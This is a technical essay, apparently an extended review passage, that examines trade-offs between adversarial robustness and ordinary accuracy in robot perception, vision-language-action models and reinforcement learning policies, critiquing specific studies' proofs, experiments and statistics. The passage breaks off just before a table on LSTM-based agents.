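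The inequality compares one network's expected loss inside and outside the safety domains, so it doesn't establish whether robust training adds errors relative to standard training. For example, suppose standard training gives an expected loss of 0.3 both inside and outside the domains, and safety-domain training lowers it to 0.05 inside and 0.2 outside. The inequality holds for the network from safety-domain training, even though its expected loss is lower in both regions than under standard training.

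The assumption about δ is also too weak for the proof. It requires only that the total training objective, including the safety term, be at least δ, but the second step works only if the ordinary training loss alone is at least δ. For example, with δ = 0.1, λ = 1, an ordinary loss of 0.05 and a worst-case loss of 0.08 in every domain, the total is 0.13. The assumption holds and every domain is within the threshold, but the expected loss could be 0.08 inside the domains and 0.05 outside, the reverse of the theorem's conclusion. The proof works if the ordinary loss is assumed to be at least δ, but the conclusion then does little more than restate the assumptions.

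Under that stronger assumption, the theorem almost never applies to ordinary adversarial training. Each training input is then inside a domain with the same label, so its loss is at most δ. The average loss can therefore be at least δ only if every training input has a loss of exactly δ.

The first step of the proof depends on when training stops. The algorithm in the paper repeats its updates while the number of rounds is below a minimum *and* the safety bound is above δ, so it stops as soon as either condition fails. If the minimum is 2,000 rounds, δ is 0.1, and the bound is still 0.4 after 2,000 rounds, training stops anyway. It can also stop after a few rounds if the bound drops below δ. To ensure that training doesn't stop while the bound is above δ, the loop would have to continue while *either* condition holds.

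This may be only a printing error. Lechner writes in the thesis that training should continue until the bound is below the threshold, but the algorithm printed there has the same "and". Lechner also reports that the networks at safety levels 1 to 3 trained for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data), but this doesn't show whether their final bounds were low enough. The claim that these networks can never drive at an obstacle depends on those bounds.

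Lechner and colleagues then argue that the added errors should occur near the edges of the safety domains. Their printed formula puts the errors at least a distance K away from every domain, but their reasoning supports the opposite inequality. They assume that what a network learns about one input does not affect its performance on distant inputs. The staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues is a counterexample, because holding the curve level on the first five stairs caused the largest error on the last one.

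Lechner told TechTalks that the theoretical contributions were "limited" and that they suggest adversarial training mainly changes how much weight different parts of the data receive. That is a reasonable reading of the training objective, but the evidence that adversarial training adds errors comes from the experiments.

### Tests on a physical robot

The robot follows a person from about one metre away. One network processes camera images and switches the robot on or off when the person makes the right gesture. A second network uses LiDAR to steer the robot while it is on. No hand-written rule corrects either network, so their mistakes directly affect what the robot does.

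The gesture network is a ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,825 images in three classes, "enable", "disable" and "idle", with FGSM attacks at budgets of 0, 1 and 2 colour steps. They then tested it in seven scenarios, which included a person in a surgical mask, direct sunlight and artificial light. They counted only misread gestures that switched the robot on or off:

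| Budget ε | Training accuracy under attack | Standard validation accuracy | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

Compared with standard training, adversarial training at ε = 1 more than quadrupled the validation error but did not increase the number of switching mistakes the robot made. At ε = 2, the error was about four times higher again, and the number of mistakes rose from 2 to 18. Four of them occurred while the person walked around without giving any command. Lechner told TechTalks that such behaviour was annoying at best and could make the robot crash at worst.

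Lechner and colleagues take the spread of the 18 mistakes over all seven scenarios as evidence that the errors are transient. But their definition of a transient error requires the network to be right on similar inputs, and a count of switches does not show this. A network that is unreliable on all images would also make mistakes in every scenario. Requiring several frames in a row to agree before each switch could distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove isolated errors but not lasting ones.

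The LiDAR network learned from 2,705 labelled scans to choose among seven commands: stay, three ways of moving forward and three of moving backward. A scenario counted as completed only if the robot manoeuvred correctly from start to finish:

| Safety level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
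| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed to get around some boxes and through a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed in the same two scenarios and also could not pass through a gate. All of these failures happened while the robot was moving forward, in places where it had to drive close to obstacles. This pattern fits conditional errors much better than the gesture results fit transient ones. The networks seem to apply the rule against forward motion even to scans that only resemble the forbidden ones.

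The standard network completed every scenario, but it can be made to drive at an obstacle. Lechner and colleagues constructed a scan that showed a large object 10 cm in front of the robot, and the network still commanded forward motion. Safety-domain training aims to prevent this failure. However, an attacker would need to control the LiDAR readings to exploit it, and Lechner told TechTalks that the standard network never crashed the robot in their tests.

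Seven scenarios are too few to conclude that such a crash is unlikely. If each run had a 35% chance of ending in a crash, all seven would still avoid one about 5% of the time. The safety rules made the robot worse at its everyday task in these tests, but the tests can't show whether that loss outweighs the benefit of preventing rare crashes.

### Separating the causes

The cause of the drop in accuracy differs among these networks. At safety levels 1 and 2, the LiDAR networks fit their training data almost perfectly but do worse on new scans. The gap between training and validation accuracy grows from 14.1 points with standard training to 22.9 at level 1 and 23.7 at level 2. Raghunathan and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in 2019. With only 2,705 training scans, a shortage of data is a plausible cause.

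But the networks also trained for different numbers of epochs: according to Lechner, 20 for the standard network and 2,000 for the others. A network can overfit a small dataset in 2,000 epochs even without safety rules. Training a standard network for that long would show how much of the larger gap comes from the rules.

The level 3 network fails differently, getting only 57.3% of its training scans right. According to the thesis, the scans are spread evenly over the seven commands. A network that never gives a forward command can get at most four of the seven classes right, or 57.1% of the scans, so the level 3 network probably stopped giving forward commands. That would satisfy the safety rule and explain why the robot could not complete even the scenario without obstacles. More training data might not help. The network may be too small to combine the rule with normal driving, the optimiser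 may have converged on this easy solution, or the interval bounds may be too loose to certify a better one.

The robust gesture networks do not fit their training data under attack either. At ε = 2, their training accuracy is 32.5%. A network that always predicted "idle" would get about 45% on this dataset, and no attack could change its predictions, so adversarial training did worse than a trivial robust solution. Wide networks can fit all of CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8 steps, so fitting the training data under larger budgets is possible in some settings.

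Limited fine-tuning is a likely reason for the gesture results. Lechner and colleagues write that they updated only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting. In that case, the earlier layers keep their weights from standard training on ImageNet, and a small change to the image can greatly alter their output before it reaches the layers that are learning to resist it. Lechner gives a different account of what appears to be the same experiment, with identical results. In this account, the last layer was trained first and the whole network was then fine-tuned for two epochs, which is also very little for adversarial training. The gesture results are therefore evidence against fine-tuning a robust classifier this way, and only weak evidence that robustness and accuracy conflict in the task itself.

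The robot tests also used only one network per setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If the level 0 and level 1 networks were equally good and two of their 14 runs failed at random, both failures would occur in the level 1 network 23% of the time. Luck in the scenarios is a much less plausible explanation for the complete failure at level 3 and the rise from 2 to 18 misread gestures, but another random seed could still have produced a better or worse network. Lechner, Amini and colleagues later trained both kinds of network with five seeds per setting in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022).

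## Whether larger models and newer methods help robots

The 2021 robot trials used small or lightly fine-tuned networks and basic adversarial training, so better methods might have avoided the damage. In their 2022 study, Lechner and colleagues trained 456 models to find out. The models covered three tasks: driving a simulated car, recognising gestures, and steering a robot by LiDAR. The study tried five changes that had shown promise in image classification or in theory:

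- larger networks, because Bubeck and Sellke's law ties a smooth fit to the number of parameters
- vision transformers, which split an image into tiles and learn how to combine them
- smooth activation functions in place of the ReLU
- stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training
- AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the images

### Driving in a simulator

The driving network predicts how sharply the road ahead curves from a camera image. It learned from recordings of a human driver on a test track in summer and winter. The baseline network had 440,000 parameters, the enlarged version 7.7 million, and the vision transformer 2 million. Lechner and colleagues trained each type of network without attacks and with attack budgets of 1 to 8 colour steps. Their attack, I-FGSM, replaces the single jump of FGSM with several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient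 before each one.

For every combination of model and budget, they ran 400 closed-loop drives in VISTA, a simulator built on recorded drives, with 100 each in summer, winter and autumn and 100 at night. The summer and winter drives used new recordings of familiar conditions, but the training data contained no autumn or night images. A drive counted as a crash if the car left the road.

Most models with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter drives. This is much stronger evidence of safe driving than the seven scenarios of 2021, because a model that crashed on more than 1.5% of drives would have less than a 5% chance of completing 200 in a row. At large budgets, the enlarged network and the transformer crashed less often than the baseline, but no model drove safely. Stronger weight decay helped only at small budgets, and the smooth activation function made the driving worse.

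Adversarial training also hurt driving in the two unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. The training objective covers only changes of up to 8 colour steps, and a change of season can alter an image by far more, so resistance to small perturbations need not carry over to natural changes in the scene. The staircase problem suggests how the harm could arise, since extra constraints near the training data can worsen predictions farther away, but the driving experiment does not test this explanation.

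None of these drives included an attack, so the results show how much adversarial training worsens ordinary driving, but not how many crashes it would prevent if someone attacked the camera images.

### Gestures and two sets of images

For gesture recognition, Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of six pre-trained networks, with five random seeds per setting. They measured robust accuracy on validation images from the original dataset, under an I-FGSM attack with a budget of 8, and test accuracy on 459 new images without an attack. These were meant to resemble real use of the robot and had no accidental link in time or place to the training images.

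Robust accuracy can exceed test accuracy here because the two are measured on different images. For example, a ResNet50 trained at ε = 4 scored 77.0% under attack on the old images but only 68.6% without an attack on the new ones. On a single set of images, accuracy under a true worst-case attack cannot exceed accuracy without one, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The difference between the two columns below therefore does not measure the effect of the attack.

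| Network and training | Test accuracy, new images | Robust accuracy, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ResNet50, standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, ε = 8 with AWP | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| ViT-Large, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, ε = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large, ε = 8 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Adversarial training still lowered accuracy when AWP was used with the ResNet50, and when ViT-Large, a transformer with 304 million parameters, was trained without AWP. When ViT-Large was trained with AWP, its test accuracy was 3 points higher than with standard training. That difference is about as large as the variation between seeds, so the safer conclusion is that adversarial training did not lower this network's accuracy.

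Standard training may also have worked poorly for ViT-Large. The smallest network of each family had the highest test accuracy after standard training, even though larger pre-trained networks usually do at least as well. All the networks used the same learning rate, and the larger ones may have overfitted the training set, which had fewer than 2,000 images. If so, adversarial training with AWP could have helped by limiting the overfitting. The robust ViT-Large is still 5.2 points less accurate than ViT-Small, the best network after standard training.

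Some of the other networks learned almost nothing. A ResNet101 trained at ε = 8 scored 43.9% on attacked validation images and 41.7% on the test images, while a network that always predicted "idle" would score about 45% and 41%.

### Does the cost outweigh the gain?

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy "outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude". In the best gesture results, however, going from the standard ViT-Small to the robust ViT-Large lowers test accuracy by 5.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 88.9 points, so the gain is about 17 times the loss.

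Points of robust accuracy matter only if someone attacks the robot. Suppose a fraction q of all images come from an attacker, and treat the two image sets as comparable. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall if

$$88.9\,q>5.2\,(1-q),$$

which requires q to be above about 5.5%, or one image in 18. A robot that nobody attacks is better off with the standard network. One could reasonably conclude that adversarial training is not worth its cost for such a robot, but that depends on how likely an attack is, and the accuracies alone can't settle it.

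The gain may also be smaller than it looks. The standard ViT-Large kept 20.8% of its accuracy at ε = 8 without robust training, whereas standard networks on CIFAR-10 keep almost none under PGD. I-FGSM may therefore have failed to find many perturbations that would fool this network, and a stronger attack could lower the 89.7% as well.

Elsewhere in the paper, Lechner and colleagues instead compare the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the improvement from the newer methods, which they put at single digits. But adding AWP to ViT-Large at ε = 8 raised test accuracy by 41.7 points. This version of the claim fits LiDAR control better.

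### Certified LiDAR control

The third task repeated the safety-domain training of 2021. Lechner and colleagues widened the original 360,000-parameter network in three steps, up to 5.7 million parameters. They replaced the smooth activation function from the driving test with ELU, which is also smooth, because the earlier function can decrease as its input increases, which does not suit their interval bounds.

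No certified network reached 80% validation accuracy, the level Lechner and colleagues consider necessary for acceptable driving. The best averages were 78.7% at safety level 1, 78.5% at level 2 and 53.9% at level 3, while the best standard network reached 85.7%. ELU and stronger weight decay mostly made the certified networks worse. At level 2, certification lowered the original network's accuracy by 6.9 points, and the widest network recovered 2.2 of them. At level 3, certification lowered it by 31.4 points, and the widest network recovered 2.1. The loss exceeds the improvement by an order of magnitude only at level 3.

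The 80% threshold is uncertain. In 2021 the robot completed every scenario at 84.7% validation accuracy and failed two at 76.8%, so any threshold between those figures would fit equally well, and 78.7% falls in that range. The later study did not run the new networks on the robot. It also kept the unequal training times of 2021, so overfitting may still explain part of the difference.

A lack of parameters probably doesn't explain the remaining loss. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a network needs roughly one parameter per number in the training data, ignoring constants. The 2,705 training scans contain about 1.5 million distance readings, and the two widest networks have 3.2 and 5.7 million parameters. But the law concerns smoothness around the training data, and the safety domains cover far more than that. In the driving experiment, by contrast, each image contains 23,040 colour values,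 so by this count even the enlarged network has enough parameters for only about 330 images. It was probably still too small to meet the law's condition.

### Fine-tuning vision-language-action models

More recent driving research has focused on attacks and detecting them. *AD²* (2026) tests attacks on two driving models in closed-loop simulation and adds a detector, and *Off the Rails* (2026) studies attacks that make driving planners collide or leave the road. Few papers from 2025 or 2026 report how well an adversarially trained network drives both with and without an attack.

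There is more evidence about vision-language-action models, large pre-trained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Most of it concerns adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker places in the camera's view. Researchers usually test the models on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated robot-arm tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long).

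Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned only the visual encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into internal features. Write E₀ for the original encoder, E for the new one, v for an image and v ⊕ δ for the same image with a patch. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2 .$$

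The first term keeps the features of ordinary images as they were, and the second changes the features of patched images to match them. As in robust self-training, a standard model provides the targets. The rest of the network stays unchanged and receives nearly the same features it was trained on.

Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open model with a single camera. Their own attack, EDPA, changes the encoder's features as much as possible and also disturbs the match between image and instruction. An older attack, UADA, aims directly at the robot's actions. These are success rates before and after the fine-tuning:

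| Suite | No attack | EDPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 60.6% | 1.1% → 34.6% |
| Object | 88.0% → 82.7% | 0.0% → 41.4% | 7.5% → 41.2% |
| Goal | 73.1% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 26.1% | 1.4% → 8.4% |
| Long | 51.9% → 51.0% | 0.0% → 8.8% | 0.4% → 2.6% |

The average loss without an attack is only about 1.5 points, but two suites lose 3.8 and 5.3 points and another gains 4.1. On the Long suite, the defended robot still fails more than nine times in ten under attack.

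Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, applied the same defence to three models. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also has a camera on the robot's wrist, and π0 is a separate model that also uses two cameras:

| Model and suite | No attack | EDPA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 60.4% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% → 51.0% | 0.0% → 27.6% |
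| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% → 96.4% | 22.2% → 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 85.2% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% → 92.2% | 49.6% → 89.4% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% → 78.6% | 32.8% → 72.6% |

Without an attack, performance drops by an average of 1.7 points. With 500 trials per figure, chance could produce any one of these drops, but all six comparisons show one.

These losses are much smaller than those in the earlier gesture and driving experiments, probably in part because the attacks differ. Xu and colleagues use a patch that covers 5% of the image, and a robot can usually do its task from the other 95%. Lechner and colleagues use ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every colour value, so the network has no unaltered region to rely on. Large-scale pre-training and the term that preserves the original features may also help, but no experiment here separates these causes.

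### How much robustness the fine-tuning buys

The patches in the table above were made for the undefended models. Zhang and colleagues also trained new patches against each defended OpenVLA-OFT model, using the same number of steps. With the new patches, success under attack fell from 96.2% to 85.4% on Goal and from 85.2% to 43.8% on Long. The defence still helps a great deal on Long, where the original model succeeded only 10% of the time under attack, but testing with only the older patches would have overstated the gain by more than 40 points.

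Results also vary between laboratories. For the same model and defence, success under EDPA on the Goal suite is 26.1% in one paper and 60.4% in the other. This 34-point difference makes it hard to compare defences across papers.

The defence also protects poorly against some other patches. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that draws the model's attention to the patch and away from the objects it should handle. Under this attack, OpenVLA with the defence of Xu and colleagues succeeded at most 2.8% of the time on Goal and Long. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' fine-tuning method preserves the model's features and also keeps its attention on the same regions as before. It raised success under the attack to 73.0% on Goal and 43.2% on Long, and lowered success without an attack by less than half a point on either suite.

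Detecting attacks is another way to avoid losing performance when there is no attack. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses no adversarial training, but a detector that triggers a correction when it finds an attack. This raised OpenVLA's success rate under four attacks from at most 7% to between 42% and 75%. Without an attack, the success rate changed by at most 3 percentage points in tests with 100 trials per suite.

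Adversarial training can also help against ordinary disturbances. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) fine-tuned π0 with a loss modelled on TRADES, which combines the usual loss with losses under worst-case changes to the actions and the inputs. Training concentrated on the kinds of disturbance that do the most harm. Average success under 17 disturbances, such as dead pixels, motor noise and reworded instructions, rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without a disturbance fell from 96.0% to 95.5%.

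Training on random input disturbances did worse on both measures, with 61.8% and 94.8%. The advantage of worst-case training varied by type of disturbance. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, but success under external forces, which the training had not included, rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The tests did not include an image attack optimised against the finished model.

### A theoretical limit that does not bind

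Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, claims to prove that vision-language-action models must trade one kind of performance for the other. The proof measures capability by how much information the robot's action A carries about an expert's action A\*. Robustness is the information that the attacked action shares with the unattacked one, minus any information that the unattacked action carries about the perturbation. With H for entropy, I for shared information, X for the input and X̃ for its attacked version, the theorem is

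$$\text{capability}+\text{robustness}\ \le\ H(A^*)+I(X;\tilde X).$$

The proof shows separately that capability is at most H(A\*) and robustness is at most I(X; X̃), then adds the two inequalities. This doesn't imply that one must fall when the other rises, since the proof allows both to reach their limits at once.

The sum of capability and robustness also stays far below the limit. For OpenVLA at a budget of 4/255, Tai estimates the right-hand side at about 5,000 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Capability cannot exceed H(A\*), which is about 26 nats. The model outputs seven numbers with 256 possible values each, which can carry at most 7 ln 256 = 38.8 nats, so robustness cannot exceed that. Their sum is therefore at most about 65 nats. A tighter version of the bound gives between 86 and 142 nats at 8/255, which is still above this maximum.

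Tai also writes that adversarial fine-tuning typically lowers ordinary accuracy by 5% to 15%. The patch experiments on LIBERO mostly show smaller losses, but training against perturbations of the whole image could well cause larger ones.

### Physical robots and tasks that need colour

Tests on physical robots confirm that fine-tuning helps against printed patches. In their study of transfer between tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that π0 on a robot arm succeeded 68.0% of the time without a patch and 20.3% with one, averaged over four tasks. Fine-tuning raised the success rate with a patch to 48.5%. They did not test the fine-tuned model without a patch, so it is unknown whether the defence lowers normal performance on that arm. Guo and colleagues made that comparison on a different arm, and both the original and the robust π0 succeeded every time when nothing disturbed them. The tasks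 were too easy to reveal a small loss in performance, though a large one would have shown.

An average over many tasks can also hide the loss of one ability. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a defended policy kept a high success rate on greyscale images, which suggests that it had largely stopped using colour. On real tasks that required distinguishing colours, its success rate without an attack fell to at most 47.5%, well below that of the undefended policy. A form of adversarial training designed to preserve colour information reached 97.5% on such tasks without an attack and 92.5% under attack. The large loss therefore came from how the first defence treated colour, and was avoidable on these tasks.

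## Policies trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, without the recorded right answer for every input that a robot learning from demonstrations has. Training adjusts the agent's policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over a run. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ, often 0.99, at every step. Standard return is the policy's return without an attacker, and robust return is its return against the worst permitted attacker.

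Adversarial training is harder for a policy than for an image classifier because the policy's actions determine its training data, while a classifier sees the same photographs whatever it answers. If an attack makes a simulated robot fall over in the first second of every attempt, the policy gets no data on walking. An early error also changes every later state, so an attacker can plan ahead and steer the agent towards a state where one more mistake would lose a lot of reward. And a low reward doesn't show whether the agent chose badly or acted sensibly on false information.

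An attacker can interfere with an agent's observations, its actions, or the dynamics of its environment. An attack on observations falsifies what the agent sees without changing the environment, for example by shifting a car's GPS reading to the wrong side of a wall. It is the only one of the three that hides the true state from the agent. An attack on actions changes what the agent does, for example by weakening a motor command. An attack on the dynamics changes how the environment responds, for example by making a robot heavier or the floor more slippery.

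### Falsified observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, described attacks on observations with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker ν and a perturbation set B(s) for each state s. One step goes as follows:

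1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker shows the agent some ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent draws an action from its policy π for the state it sees.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from the true state s.

For a fixed policy, the return under the strongest attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

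Finding this attacker is an ordinary decision problem in which the "actions" are false observations and the rewards have the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues prove that it always has a solution and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the robust return. Finding the best policy is harder because the attacker changes whenever the policy does.

Making a policy robust to an attacker who alters its observations can lower its standard return, as a two-state example shows. States A and B are equally likely, and the run lasts one step. The right action for the state earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and a safe action earns 0.6 in both states. Without an attacker, the best policy acts on its observation and earns 1. If the attacker can swap the observations, it can always show "A", which leaves the agent with no information about the state. Either of the other two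 actions then earns 0.5 on average, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.6, and only a policy that always takes the safe action guarantees that much. That policy also earns 0.6 when there is no attack, so the standard return falls from 1 to 0.6. More training would not help, because the observation no longer identifies the state. If the attacker can't make A look like B, the agent keeps its return of 1 with or without an attack.

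A policy may also mix the two behaviors. If it acts on the observation with probability t and otherwise takes the safe action, its standard return is 0.6 + 0.4t and its robust return is 0.6(1 − t). If an attack occurs in a fraction q of runs, always acting on the observation gives an average return of 1 − q, which is higher than the safe action's 0.6 when q is below 40%.

### When no policy is best everywhere

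In an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions, some policy is best from every starting state, and it needs no randomness. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that neither holds under attack. The agent can stay or move, and moving takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. Moving pays 1 in state 1, staying pays 1 in states 2 and 3, and everything else pays 0. The attacker may show any state in place of any other. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

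| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Tossing a coin does better than every deterministic policy from state 1, but always staying does better than the coin toss from states 2 and 3. A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, which means staying whenever it observes either of them. To earn anything from state 1, it would also have to move sometimes when it observes state 1. But then the attacker can show it state 1 when it is really in state 2, and it loses some of the 100. So no optimal robust policy exists in this example, at least among policies that depend only on the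 current observation.

This result is about conflicts between starting states. The averages can still be compared if each start is equally likely, in which case always staying earns 66.7 and the coin earns 50. The drop from 100 to 0 in the first two rows is more direct evidence that the best standard policy can be worthless under attack.

### Deriving the smoothness penalty

Since the best robust policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues limit how much an attacker can reduce a given policy's reward. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a false state the attacker is allowed to show it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions.

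Imagine an attacked agent and an unattacked one running side by side. As long as they are in the same state, one can match up their random choices so that they act differently with probability at most D. Counting steps from 0, the chance that they have parted by step t is at most (t + 1)D. After that, their rewards differ by at most 2R per step, where R is the largest possible reward in absolute size. Adding up the discounted differences gives

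$$V(s)-\tilde V(s)\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(t+1)D\cdot 2R\ =\ \frac{2RD}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use an earlier theorem on pairs of policies to prove a slightly tighter version of the bound. It implies that a policy loses little under attack if D, the change in its actions across the perturbation set, is small enough. The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee, because with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total return is at most 100 and the bound is 20,000D, which exceeds any possible loss once D is above 0.005. It is useful because it identifies D as a quantity to penalise.

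PPO, a widely used training method, typically draws continuous actions from a normal distribution with a mean μ(s) and a covariance C that doesn't depend on the state. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two such distributions depends only on the gap between their means. Replacing the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits gives the penalty

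$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}C^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big).$$

Training adds κ times this penalty to the usual PPO loss. As in TRADES, the penalty's gradient is zero at the unchanged input, so Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search for the worst observation or minimise a computed upper bound. They also adapt the penalty to DDPG, which outputs a single action, and to DQN, which estimates the future return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. For DQN, the penalty applies when a permitted observation brings another action's estimate too close to the preferred action's.

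A policy that acts the same way in every state has zero penalty. When κ is large, training therefore favours a policy that ignores its observations. The attacker in the two-state example forces the agent into the same kind of policy.

### Standard and robust return with the penalty

Most of the tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to move. Each cell shows the standard return, followed by the lowest return under any of five attacks. Plain adversarial training here means attacking the agent at every training step. The penalty column uses the computed upper bound.

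| Task | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 6 / 4 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 / 914 | −113 / −115 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 / 884 | 141 / 113 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 / 142 | 1,082 / −52 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 / 606 | 973 / 24 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Inverted Pendulum, DDPG | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 82 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
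| Reacher, DDPG | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.7 / −27.4 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 1,870 / 790 | 462 / 302 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The penalty raised robust return on every task. Standard return rose on four of the eight, fell slightly on three and stayed at its maximum on one. These gains in standard return came mostly on tasks with many state measurements, such as Humanoid, whose state has 376 numbers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can help on tasks that are hard to train even without an attack. This resembles the flat staircase example, where robust training improved the fit by stopping the curve from following noise.

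Results in reinforcement learning vary a lot between runs. The DDPG figures are for the agent with median robustness out of 11. The ordinary Walker2d agent's return had a standard deviation of 1,418 between episodes, so the large improvement on that task is uncertain. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per task, and most agents showed the gain in robust return.

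### Why plain adversarial training failed

Plain adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on nearly every measure in the table. Results were similar on Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, attacking half the training frames lowered a DQN agent's standard score from 21 to 10.1, and the agent still scored −21 under attack.

The PPO experiments rule out one possible explanation for such a result, that no policy can do well under the attack used in training. That attack uses the agent's own critic, a network that estimates future return, to find observations with low estimated returns. On Walker2d, an ordinary PPO agent still earned 4,589 under this attack, while the agent trained against it earned −112. On Humanoid, the figures were 5,495 and 140, respectively. Policies that do well under the attack therefore exist, but adversarial training failed to find one.

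The PPO agents failed under the conditions they had trained in, whereas an overfitted classifier does perfectly on its attacked training images and loses accuracy only on new ones. The agents probably failed because the attack degraded the experience they learned from as well as their inputs. Training with the smoothness penalty avoids this because it searches for bad observations only when computing the loss, so the agent still acts on true observations while it collects data.

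In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) later reported much smaller losses from adversarial training with a critic-based attack. Standard return fell by 13% on Hopper and 9% on Walker2d, so implementation or tuning details probably caused much of the earlier collapse. But robust return was still lower than with ordinary training on both tasks. The researchers attribute this to the attack being too weak to prepare the agent for stronger ones.

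### Learned attackers and memory

The 2021 study's remedy is to train the attacker too. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is a decision problem, so a second network can learn the attack by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own. This attacker can plan ahead and doesn't need access to the agent's weights. On Ant, an ordinary PPO agent earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. The learned attack reduced the reward to −872 by making the agent walk in the wrong direction.

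Alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA, uses this attacker during training:

1. Freeze the attacker. Let the agent act on the falsified observations and update its policy.
2. Freeze the agent. Let the attacker choose perturbations and update it to lower the agent's return.
3. Repeat.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses that adversarial training might repair. A neural network may misread an observation that still contains all the information it needs, or the policy itself may be fragile even with perfect perception. They demonstrate the second weakness in a small grid world with a target and several traps, where a table instead of a network stores the best action for every square. An attacker who could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one repeatedly made the agent walk into traps.

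An agent with memory can recover much of the lost reward. Once the attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent faces a problem with partly hidden states, and it can use past observations and actions to infer the true state. In the grid world, a controller with eight memory states earned close to the perfect reward against that attacker.

The benefit can be large in the two-state illustration. Suppose the state stays the same for ten steps and the agent sees its rewards. The agent can act on its first observation, switch to the other action if it gets no reward, and ignore all later observations. It earns 10 without an attack and 9 under the worst one, while always taking the safe action earns 6. Most of the conflict between standard and robust return disappears because the agent can infer the true state from its first reward.

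For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Each cell again gives standard return and then the lowest return, now under six attacks that include the learned one:

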